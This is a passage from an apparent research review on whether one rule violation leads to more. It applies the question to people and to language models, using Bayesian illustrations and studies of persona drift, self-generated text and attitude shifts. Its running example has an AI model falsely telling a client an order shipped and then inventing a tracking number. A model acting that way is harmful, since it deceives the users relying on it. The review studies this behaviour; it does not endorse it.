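Several of these can happen at once. Nora may find that nobody checks, feel less nervous the second time, and only then begin to wonder why people make such a fuss about honesty. In that case, the change in her standard would come after the change in her behaviour and do little to cause it.

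To isolate the effect of a weaker standard, researchers would measure what people think of a rule, then randomly assign half of them to break it. Nearly everyone in that half would have to go along, because refusals would bias the comparison, as they may have done in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. The other half would do something equally long and tiring without breaking the rule. Both groups would need to learn the same things about the chance of getting caught. The researchers would then ask how harshly participants judge a stranger who breaks the rule, and some time later tempt everyone to break it in a different setting.

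A questionnaire about morality might remind people of the rule, so a random half of each group should skip it. If participants judged cheating less harshly and then cheated more, that still wouldn't prove that the softer judgement caused the cheating. To test this, researchers would have to influence participants' standards separately after the violation, perhaps by giving some of them a persuasive argument for keeping the standard. Giving them a pill to blame for their discomfort wouldn't work, because it could also weaken the discomfort that holds people back from cheating.

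The main experiments each lack part of this design. The insect studies assigned the act and observed what people did next, but didn't measure the standard. Welsh and colleagues measured moral disengagement but let participants choose whether to cheat. Mills measured his pupils' attitudes but didn't assign the cheating or give them another contest.

One reason may be the cost of recruiting enough people. Suppose a violation shifts people's standard by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of that shift changes their later conduct by 0.3 standard deviations. The violation would then change conduct by 0.09 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3) through its effect on the standard. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

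### How far one violation could spread

If violations do cause more violations, the total may still be small. Let r be the average number of further violations that each one directly causes. The first violation causes r more, those cause r² more, and so on:

total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is between 0 and 1

Suppose each lie leads to r further lies on average. If r is 0.3, one lie leads on average to 1.43 lies in total, including the first, so the effect is real but the chain soon dies out. If r is 0.8, the total is 5. Small changes in r make a large difference near 1, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total to 10. The total grows without limit only when r reaches 1. Guilt and amends lower r and shorten the chain.

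An experiment that found only slight escalation on average could also miss a few people who get much worse. If r is 0.1 for nine people in ten and 0.9 for the tenth, the average r is 0.18, which would suggest a total of 1.22 violations for each first one. But the nine would average 1.11 each and the tenth would average 10, so the true average is 2.

None of the experiments gives a usable value of r for ordinary life. The formula counts violations without measuring their size, but Garrett and colleagues mostly observed lies getting bigger. The formula also keeps r constant from one violation to the next. The students in the 2012 experiment killed faster in the second round, but only as fast as students who had no reason to hesitate. If they had simply lost their reluctance, they would probably have killed at about the same speed in a third round.

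## Why might a language model continue as it began?

A language model can repeat a violation without guilt, habit or a need to defend itself, because it works by continuing text in a way that fits what came before. Suppose a model doing Nora's job tells a client that his order shipped this morning, when it hasn't left the warehouse. The model may have told this first lie by chance, since it will occasionally give a false answer that has a 2% probability. The lie is then part of the context, so when the client asks for a tracking number, an invented one fits the conversation better than it would have without the lie.

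A language model might continue as it began because of how developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection by many different authors. Authors tend to stay as careful or careless as they started, so earlier sentences help predict later ones. Later stages, known as post-training, teach the model to write as a helpful assistant, but the assistant's earlier sentences are still evidence about what kind of assistant is writing.

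### A past act as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for this kind of inference. If a disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, then:

P(disposition | history) ∝ P(disposition) × P(act 1 | disposition) × P(act 2 | disposition) × …

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of the disposition before any of the acts. Each of the other terms is a likelihood, the probability that an agent with that disposition would act that way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1.

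Suppose there are only two dispositions, with invented figures for each. The careful one has a prior of 0.99 and produces a violation in 2% of answers. The careless one has a prior of 0.01 and produces a violation in 60%.

| History | Probability of the careless disposition | Chance that the next answer is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 2.6% |
| One violation | 23% | 15.5% |
| Two violations | 90% | 54% |
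| One violation, then an open correction | 3% | 3.9% |

At first, the chance of a violation is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 2.6%. A violation is 30 times as likely from a careless agent as from a careful one, so each violation multiplies the odds of carelessness by 30. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 30 to 99 after one violation, and reach 900 to 99 after two. The chance of another violation can't rise above 60%, because even a careless agent commits one in only 60% of its answers.

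In the last row, the agent openly corrects its violation. A careful agent would do this with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.1, so the correction divides the odds of carelessness by nine. Ordinary compliant answers lower the odds more slowly, and it would take about four of them to cancel out one violation.

The arithmetic is the same as for the salespeople whose first lie was a sign of the second but not its cause, but a model's prediction produces its next act. Deleting the false sentence would lower the chance of another violation from 15.5% to 2.6%, and inserting a false sentence that the model never wrote would raise the chance by the same amount. One violation can therefore cause another without any change in how the model evaluates lying. This could produce self-consistent drift, in which each step fits the steps before it but the conversation moves away from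 its initial standard.

### How this compares with self-perception

The formula resembles the inference in Bem's self-perception theory. In both, an act is less informative about the agent when there was outside pressure to perform it. Suppose the model had been instructed to say that the goods had shipped, and that a careful agent would obey with probability 0.5 and a careless one with probability 0.6. The lie is then almost no evidence of which kind of agent the model is, and the chance of a later, unforced violation rises only from 2.6% to 2.7%.

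The prior has much the same role as inner feelings in Bem's theory. If training had raised the prior for the careful disposition to 0.9999, one violation would increase the chance of another only from 2.0% to 2.2%. Similarly, someone who has always felt strongly about keeping promises learns little about herself from breaking one.

But Bem's theory explains an attitude the person holds, while the formula only predicts the next act. A novelist can write a liar's next line without coming to approve of lying, and a model could continue a careless assistant's text without rating lying any more favourably. A new conversation also starts from the original prior, whereas the people in Bem's theory can't return to their old attitude because they can't recall it.

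### Where real models may depart from the formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a version of this formula on small open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025). They put up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a certain personality, such as a narcissistic or psychopathic one, in the context window and measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit it too. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as the formula predicts.

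However, each extra example counted for less than the one before. In the researchers' version of the formula, N examples provide evidence in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is a discount they estimate from the model's behaviour. In the plain formula, α is 0. If α were 0.5 in the illustration, two violations would count as about 1.4, and the chance of a third would be 34% instead of 54%.

The researchers' equation closely predicted behaviour they hadn't used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. But they supplied all the examples, so the results don't show whether a model gives the same weight to its own acts.

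Some repetition may be simple copying. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns, then repeated the question. On problems about shapes, this reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. In a multiple-choice test of seven smaller models, at least three-quarters of the wrong answers after ten such turns matched the planted one. The models may have just copied that answer, without any inference about how careless the assistant is.

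Copying is a less likely explanation for the results in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). At each turn, a model looked up a new number and added it to a running total, while the researchers controlled how many of the earlier totals in the context were wrong. The researchers marked each addition relative to the previous total, so one mistake didn't automatically make the next answer count as wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, even in very large models that were nearly perfect when the earlier totals were all correct.

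Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering maintained their accuracy even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task more than likely continuations. A history of errors in the context window therefore doesn't guarantee more errors. But an arithmetic mistake isn't a moral violation, so a history of lying might still influence the same models.

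The formula also assumes that past acts affect the next one only through what they reveal about the disposition. But a careful person who notices a mistake may be extra careful for a while, and developers can try to train models to do something similar. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted errors. When earlier assistant turns contained errors, these models were 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They weren't always better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts, though.

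The user's words may also matter more than the model's own. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how far the internal activity of three open models moved from the pattern typical of writing as an assistant. The models stayed close to that pattern while helping simulated users with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell relative to that pattern, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

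Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. This suggests that the subject of the conversation caused much of the drift. But the finding isn't a clean test of how much the model's own words contributed, because users also respond to what the model has written.

### More certainty about its own text

In the plain formula, it makes no difference whether the model wrote a sentence or someone else placed it in the model's turn, which is known as a prefill. Post-trained models do respond differently to on-policy text, meaning text they produced themselves. The evidence comes from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

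H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next piece, and the sum covers all of them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two equally likely pieces give an entropy of 0.69 nats, while two with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, collected answers from five post-trained models to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. They fed every answer to every model and calculated the entropy of each model's predictions. Each model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn, but it remained when the text appeared in the user's turn or without chat formatting. The base version of that model, which had only been pretrained, showed almost no gap on the same texts.

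Asvin G. and Lindsey summarise the difference as three to four times lower entropy on a model's own text, but the gap varied greatly with model size. It was essentially zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

They also tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, from different stages of training.

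| Latest stage of training | What the stage does | Gap between the model's own text and other models' text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Teaches the model to predict text of many kinds | Essentially none |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teaches it to imitate example answers | Lower entropy on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn |
| Direct preference optimisation | Teaches it to favour the better of two answers | Lower entropy on its own text in all three formats |
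| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards answers that software can check | A wider gap in all three formats |

The effect appeared before the last of these stages, so a model doesn't seem to need practice on its own outputs to develop it.

Part of the explanation seems to be that a model's own text contains few surprises, because it consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave a high probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey altered a model's internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, and found that less surprise lowered the entropy of its next prediction, making it more certain. The token that follows is then likely to be less surprising too. This feedback could help a model continue in whatever direction it has started.

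The subject of post-trained Llama's reply also tended to be fixed before the first word. Across 50 replies to a vague request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it wrote about the same subject far more often than the base model did. When the researchers prefilled an opening about a different food, the entropy of its output rose.

A model can become more certain without changing its values, because entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, not which answers they favor. Suppose a model could answer a client in 50 equally likely ways, 49 truthful and one a lie. Its entropy is 3.9 nats. If it shifts to giving one truthful answer 98% of the time and the lie 2% of the time, its entropy falls to 0.1 nats but its chance of lying hasn't changed. Its entropy would also be 0.1 nats if it told the lie 98% of the time and gave that truthful answer 2% of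 the time.

A model can also be certain when it is wrong. When Nam and colleagues planted ten wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, Gemma-2-9B's answers had an entropy of zero, meaning it chose the same option essentially every time. The researchers had picked the wrong answers at random, so the model had no particular tendency to choose them beforehand.

To test whether on-policy text affects conduct, researchers would need to compare a model's behavior after a violation it wrote with its behavior after an identical one it didn't write. Asvin G. and Lindsey's questions were about topics such as coffee and earthquakes, with no moral rule at stake. But their results are a reason not to assume that a model will respond to a prefilled lie exactly as it would to its own.

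### Does drift keep growing?

If every violation made the next more likely, one might expect long conversations to get steadily worse. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off instead. They describe it with a recurrence, an equation that calculates each turn's drift from that of the turn before:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

D(t) is the drift at turn t, g is the systematic change, which can become negative when drift is large, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. Suppose each turn adds 2 units of drift while half of the previous drift fades. Starting from zero, drift rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. A single reminder that removed 2 units would help for only a few turns, but a reminder every turn that removed 1 unit each time would lower the long-run level from 4 to 2.

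Dongre and colleagues studied three open models in two kinds of task. In one, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while the user made requests that conflicted with those rules. In the other, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Drift fluctuated but didn't grow steadily. When the researchers reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7, average drift fell by 6% to 12%, and another model rated their replies as fitting the goal better.

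They measured drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another, and compared each model with GPT-4.1 on the same conversation. The result reflects differences in wording as well as conduct, and doesn't measure values. It would also miss any change that both models shared, so if a lie in the conversation made both equally likely to lie again, it could show no drift.

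The evidence for a force that pulls drift back is also weak. Dongre and colleagues estimated the long-run level of drift by fitting a straight line to the change in drift by the next turn against current drift. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05. A slope of −1 means that the next turn's drift doesn't depend on the current turn's, as would happen if drift varied randomly around an average. The researchers describe a consistent fall in the estimated level with reminders, but for this model it rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

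Eight turns is also very short compared with the sessions in which models now write software. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly coding, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. At various points they copied the context and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a new conversation, a model usually gave a cautious reply about not having preferences, but after a long session it might simply choose Python.

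This shift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated session caused a similar shift, so the shift didn't depend on what had happened in that conversation. Its average size is uncertain, because the models that judged the replies disagreed even about its direction. It varied widely between models. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted the most and GPT-6 hardly at all.

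Drift may settle at a point that depends more on training than on the model's first act. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, the assistant character moves towards whichever mode training reinforced most. If so, one early lie wouldn't necessarily determine how the whole conversation goes. But the model can still settle at an unsafe level, as in the illustration with two dispositions, where the chance of a violation levels off at 60%.

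Reminders have also helped newer models stay in character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each.

| What the researchers added | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| The full description of the character | 35–38% |
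| An instruction about the specific behaviours that had changed | 87% |

The last method had an advantage because a second model wrote the instructions using ratings on the same symptom scale used to measure drift. Even so, none of the methods stopped drift completely.

Ding and colleagues also found that a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant restored its usual caution. In a separate test of whether models followed formatting instructions, a similar exchange without that reminder worked about as well, so some of the benefit may come from any clear new instruction.

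These experiments measured a character's symptoms, a cautious manner and instruction-following. A reminder that helps with those might help less when a model has just lied, especially if the lie helped it complete its task.

### Context, notes and weights

How long drift lasts depends on what carries it from one act to the next. That can be the context window, saved notes or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets.

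| What carries the drift | How it affects a later answer | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The context window | The false sentence is part of the text the model is continuing | Deleting the sentence or starting a new conversation |
| Saved notes or memory | Software copies a note about the shipment into a later context window | Correcting or deleting the note |
| The weights | Training has changed the model's predictions, even in conversations that don't mention the shipment | More training, or going back to an earlier version of the model |

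When a context window fills up, software often replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. Ding and colleagues found that compaction generally didn't reset the drift. Across 169 compactions, the average drift changed by only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

The wording of a note about a violation could matter a great deal. If the note reads "the order shipped this morning", a later conversation starts with the lie as an apparent fact. The model may repeat it to the client, and nothing in the note would suggest that anyone had broken a rule. If the note reads "I wrongly told the client that his order had shipped", it works more like the open correction in the illustration.

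Researchers can test whether the weights have changed by starting a new conversation without any notes and comparing the model with an earlier version. If it breaks the rule more often than the earlier version did, training must be the cause, because the old conversation can no longer influence the model.

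## Does a language model shift its stated attitude to match what it has written?

Researchers can run the essay experiment on a language model almost exactly as psychologists run it on students. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, did so with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. (Eddie Harmon-Jones, who defended the choice effect in people against the 39-laboratory replication, was one of the team.)

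The researchers told GPT-4o that they were collecting essays about Russian president Vladimir Putin. They said it could freely choose whether to present him as a good leader or a bad one. In some runs they added that they already had a few unfavourable essays and needed more favourable ones, and in others they said the reverse. In control runs they asked for an essay about the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve used in statistics.

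After GPT-4o wrote about 600 words, the researchers announced an unrelated task. They told it not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It then rated him from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and how visionary he was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next.

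The first study had 150 runs, 50 for each kind of essay. Compared with the control runs, a favourable essay raised the combined rating by d = 2.16 and an unfavourable one lowered it by d = 1.80. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are much larger than those in experiments on people, but the comparison is misleading because d is larger when ratings are less spread out. Students disagree with one another about politics, whereas 50 runs of one model differ mostly because of chance in word selection. A one-point change in a rating gives a d of 2 when the typical spread is half a point, but only 0.67 when it is a point and a half.

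It is also unclear whether both essays went against GPT-4o's attitude. In some answers, it rated Putin between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad". If that was its usual opinion, an unfavourable essay would not have conflicted with it, and dissonance theory gives little reason to expect a shift. Croyle and Cooper used students who argued for their own side as a comparison group for this reason. Yet GPT-4o's ratings moved almost as far after unfavourable essays as after favourable ones.

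Lehr and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the first study. A page of praise for Putin in the context window may by itself lead to a more favourable rating. They call this a context window effect, and they expected it to be the same whether or not the model had a choice about the essay.

### Giving the model a choice

The second study tested this with 900 runs, 150 in each of six groups. Half the runs used the same prompts as before. In the rest, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular kind of essay and that they insisted on it. The figures below are average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the study's overall average.

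| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 | +0.40 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Unfavourable to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.17 |

Apparent choice made GPT-4o's ratings of Putin more extreme in both directions. The difference was large for favourable essays (d = 0.98) and small for unfavourable ones (d = 0.25). The result for unfavourable essays depended a little on how the researchers scored the answers, because GPT-4o sometimes described Putin in words that didn't match its numerical rating. When they used only the numerical ratings, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

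The effect of choice was more similar for favourable and unfavourable essays than those two values of d suggest. The choice wording raised ratings slightly even in the control runs, where the essay was about the normal distribution. Measured against those runs, choice added about 0.29 to the shift after favourable essays and 0.27 after unfavourable ones. But about three-quarters of the shift occurred without any choice.

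GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice and then been more influenced by them. To check, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on how favourable they were, how favourable their author seemed, how clear they were and how satisfying a reader would find the argument. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice, though they could still miss a relevant difference between the essays. A stricter test, possible with a model but not with people, would be to place the same finished essay after both the choice prompt and the no-choice prompt and compare the ratings GPT-4o then gives.

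A bigger problem is that the prompts differed in more than choice. In the no-choice runs, the researchers gave the order twice, said "I insist" and named the side they wanted in the request. In the choice runs, they mentioned other essays and asked for a case for either side. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and running the same prompt 150 times can't separate the effect of choice from the effect of that particular prompt. To separate them, researchers would need many differently worded prompts of each kind, preferably on other topics as well as Putin.

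Even if choice itself caused the difference, a context window effect could explain it, contrary to what Lehr and colleagues expected. An essay written under orders, like the instructed lie in the earlier illustration, is weaker evidence of its writer's views. Suppose 30% of writers admire Putin and that, when politely asked for a favourable essay, 90% of the admirers and 50% of the others write one. The chance that the writer of a favourable essay admires Putin is 44%. If an order makes 95% of admirers and 90% of the others comply, the chance is 31%. A model that has learned to predict what writers say next would therefore rate Putin more favourably after the freely written essay. The same inference applies when someone else wrote the essay.

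Lehr and colleagues go further, arguing that if choice affects a model's attitude, the model must have some functional counterpart of a self that did the choosing, at least as a point of reference. They add that this doesn't imply consciousness, or that GPT-4o experiences dissonance as people do. But the inference to a self seems too quick, because a model could make the same distinction about a character in a story, and nobody would conclude that the character had a self. A more informative test would be to tell the model that somebody else had freely chosen to write the essay, or had written it under orders, and then ask what that person thinks of Putin. If choice made the same difference there, a self wouldn't be needed to explain GPT-4o's ratings of its own attitude.

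Lehr and colleagues treat a larger shift under free choice as a well-established human pattern, but the 39-laboratory replication found no such effect. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people dissonance theory describes than like the students in the largest test of the theory. This may be because its training text presumably included decades of books and papers that report the choice effect as fact, and the prompts closely followed the standard wording of dissonance experiments.

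### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue in a published critique, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that the model's own authorship had nothing to do with the result. They repeated the first study three times, and each time either had GPT-4o write the essay or supplied one themselves. They used the ordinary chat interface the first time and sent the prompts from a program the second time. The third time, they put the whole exchange, including the essay, into a single block of text and labelled it as coming from either the user or the model.

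GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the slant of the essay in every version, including those in which the user had supplied the essay. Similarly, *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models switched sides on political claims when the prompt contained arguments against their first position.

This is good evidence that an essay can move a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it, but weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference. People can also be persuaded by an essay they only read, and that wouldn't show that writing one affects them in the same way. The effect could also be larger in one condition than in the other. Cummins and colleagues' broader claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is hard to reconcile with evidence that post-trained models are more certain when continuing text they wrote themselves.

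They make a second, more philosophical argument. Everything in a conversation affects a model through its context window, so "context window effect" can't name a rival explanation. I think this is right, but it is still useful to ask which features of the context change the model's rating. Everything that affects a student's attitude goes through the student's brain, and psychologists still want to know whether the arguments, the choice or the discomfort mattered.

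In their critique, Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study and never varied choice. Their results therefore account for most of the shift but provide no evidence about the extra shift under apparent choice.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they deny treating it as human. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critique's claim about the evidence. The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest, because Lehr and colleagues had already allowed that a context window effect might explain the shift in the no-choice runs, which made up most of the overall shift.

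To settle the remaining questions, researchers would have to vary both who writes the essay and whether the writer freely chose to write it. If free choice increased the shift in the model's ratings only when the model was the writer, that would be evidence of an effect specific to the model's own acts. If it also increased the shift when the user was the writer, the model would seem to be responding to what the choice reveals about an author. Neither result would be evidence of discomfort. Researchers would need a separate measure of that, and nobody has established one for a language model.

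### Programming the theories into simulated people

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, instead wrote the psychological theories into the software. They had the language model Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments. Each simulated participant had a personality, invented memories and a reason for signing up. Before each action, the software gave the model a series of questions and added its answers to the text from which the model produced the action.

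The questions depended on the theory. Under Festinger's theory, the model listed the participant's attitudes and beliefs and checked them for conflicts. If it found an important one, it recorded that the participant felt discomfort, proposed three ways to resolve the conflict and added the most plausible one to the participant's memory as a thought. Under Aronson's, only conflicts that threatened the participant's view of themselves as moral or competent counted. The questions for Bem's theory were what kind of person the participant was, what kind of situation this was and what such a person would do in it. A fourth kind of participant had no theory and skipped this reasoning.

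In one experiment, participants rated three products from 1 to 8, chose one of two to take home, and rated all three again. The choice was hard if they had rated the two products similarly and easy if they hadn't. Each figure in the table is the average change in the chosen product's rating over 50 simulations.

| Participant | After a hard choice | After an easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| People in Brehm's original study | +0.86 | +0.47 |
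| Simulated, Festinger's theory | +1.18 | +0.15 |
| Simulated, Aronson's theory | +1.55 | +0.29 |
| Simulated, Bem's theory | +1.45 | −0.50 |
| Simulated, no theory | +0.20 | +0.02 |

Matyas and colleagues report that the participants with a theory also reproduced the expected results in the other two experiments, a version of Festinger and Carlsmith's dull task and one in which people expect to have to eat a worm. The participant without a theory showed no attitude change in any of them.

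We can't tell from these results which theory is true, and Matyas and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They adjusted the simulations by hand until the participants with a theory produced the known effects. They even told the Festinger version that people usually rationalise a completed act instead of reversing it. The known effects may also be partly wrong, since Chen and Risen showed that the usual analysis of choices like these can find a change where there is none. The work does show how much the original theories left unspecified. In early versions, for instance, every participant waited in a café before the experiment, which alone caused conflicts for characters who disliked public places.

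The programmed reasoning also didn't always produce the result Festinger would have expected. In one example, a participant called Priya agreed to tell the next person that a tedious task was enjoyable, in exchange for $5. She resolved the conflict by deciding that $5 was a reasonable amount for a quick favour, which justified the lie without changing her opinion of the task.

GPT-4o shifted its stated attitude with no special reasoning, while the participant simulated with Gemma 2 needed to have the reasoning written in. The difference between the models may be part of the explanation, but the texts they were continuing also differed. GPT-4o had just written 600 words for or against Putin and had given no earlier rating, so the essay was the only opinion in the conversation. The simulated participant had written no arguments about the products, but its memory contained its first ratings,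 and repeating them was the simplest way to be consistent.

Independent evidence suggests that a model is less likely to change an earlier answer when it can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and later to give a final answer, sometimes with advice from a supposed second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first one, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and the advice didn't contradict it.

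On this reading, both models stayed close to the opinions already in their context. The participants with a theory could fit the same pattern, because the software added a written rationalisation to their memory and the model continued from it. Their discomfort was a sentence in that text, and no other part of the simulation had to feel or represent it.

### Newer models

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are newer than GPT-4o. They asked each model for its position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had it debate another model for ten rounds and then asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in about 55% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in about 25%.

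In a debate, a model writes arguments for its assigned side but also reads its opponent's, so either could cause a shift in its stated position. The opponent's arguments were probably enough to shift GPT-5, which changed its position in 73% of cases when another model only tried to persuade it with information. Geng and colleagues also measured the models' behavior, such as which tool they picked for a task when each option implied a position. Claude 4 Sonnet's choices shifted in 40% of cases after a debate, noticeably more often than its stated positions did. A model's stated attitude can therefore understate how much its behavior has changed.

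The most direct evidence about a model's own position comes from Wang and Koch's *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026). They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded the answer on a seven-point scale to which each model gave the highest probability. They then repeated each dilemma with a false statement that the model had previously given a different answer. In other runs, they attributed that answer to the user or to another AI. They counted the model as adopting the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original one.

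GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 91% of the time when the researchers attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 44% when they attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Much of this effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, removing "your" from "Note that your previous answer was" reduced the rate from 81% to 13%.

This complicates Cummins and colleagues' conclusion, since it concerns the same model. Attribution had a very large effect when GPT-4o was given only a number on a scale, perhaps because it had little other information. A 600-word essay contains arguments, which can have an effect no matter who wrote them.

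Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer and checked whether the model still preferred the planted one.

| Model | Adopted a planted answer presented as its own | Still preferred a planted answer after the challenge, among cases where it had adopted one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 28% |
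| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 27% |

The newer models in this group were much harder to mislead about their own past. GPT-5.4's results differed by only five percentage points depending on whether the answer was attributed to itself or to another AI. The gap for Qwen-3.7-Max was still 27 points.

Wang and Koch interpret the last column as commitment, meaning that a model defends a position once it has adopted it. I doubt the experiment can show this. The challenge was a separate request, in which the researchers restated the dilemma and the planted answer and added the counterargument, so the model had no record of having adopted a position. A simpler reading is that the planted statement sometimes outweighed the counterargument. This would also explain why GPT-4o was equally persistent whether the planted answer was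 presented as its own, the user's or another AI's.

A model's starting view also limited how far it moved. In another of their studies, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its real answer and then argued for a different one. The models moved much more towards positions near their own than towards distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't move at all in 157 trials where the proposed answer was four or more points away. This looks like the latitude of acceptance in people. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper found that acts outside that range could change people's attitudes too, apparently through discomfort, but that second process isn't needed to explain the models' behaviour.

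None of the models in these dilemmas had actually given the planted answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, came a little closer by placing a one-word answer in the model's own turn, as a prefill, and then asking a different question about the same subject. After "Is chess a sport?", for example, the next question might be whether chess is mainly a hobby. Armstrong tested 22 open models on 3,600 such pairs and measured what he calls the coupling:

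coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no"

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If a model would say "yes" half the time after a first "no", a coupling of 0.7 means it would say "yes" about 67% of the time after a first "yes". A coupling below zero means that a first "yes" makes a second "yes" less likely. Some coupling is reasonable. For example, someone who thinks chess is a sport has grounds to doubt that it is mainly a hobby.

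In each model, Armstrong found a single pattern of internal activity that carried most of the first answer's influence on the later one across all the topics. When he held this pattern at its average level, at most 17% of that influence remained, whereas doing the same to a random pattern left most of it intact. The models had no choice about the first answer, and its single word contained no arguments that could persuade them. An earlier answer can therefore influence a later one without choice or persuasive arguments.

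The influence sometimes worked against agreement. When Armstrong strengthened the pattern by a fixed amount, the second answer moved away from agreement for at most 21% of questions in models that had only been pretrained. In their instruction-tuned versions the figure was between 14% and 49%, and in one later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it was 96%. In that model, changing only the instructions at the start of the conversation could reverse the pattern's effect. Whether a model agrees with its last answer or moves away from it therefore seems to depend heavily on its later training and on the prompt.

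## Does a language model excuse and continue its own past violations?

After breaking a rule, a language model might rate the violation as less serious than it otherwise would, or it might keep breaking the rule. The first possibility is easier to test, because researchers can show a model the same act once as its own earlier output and once in a user's message, and compare the ratings.

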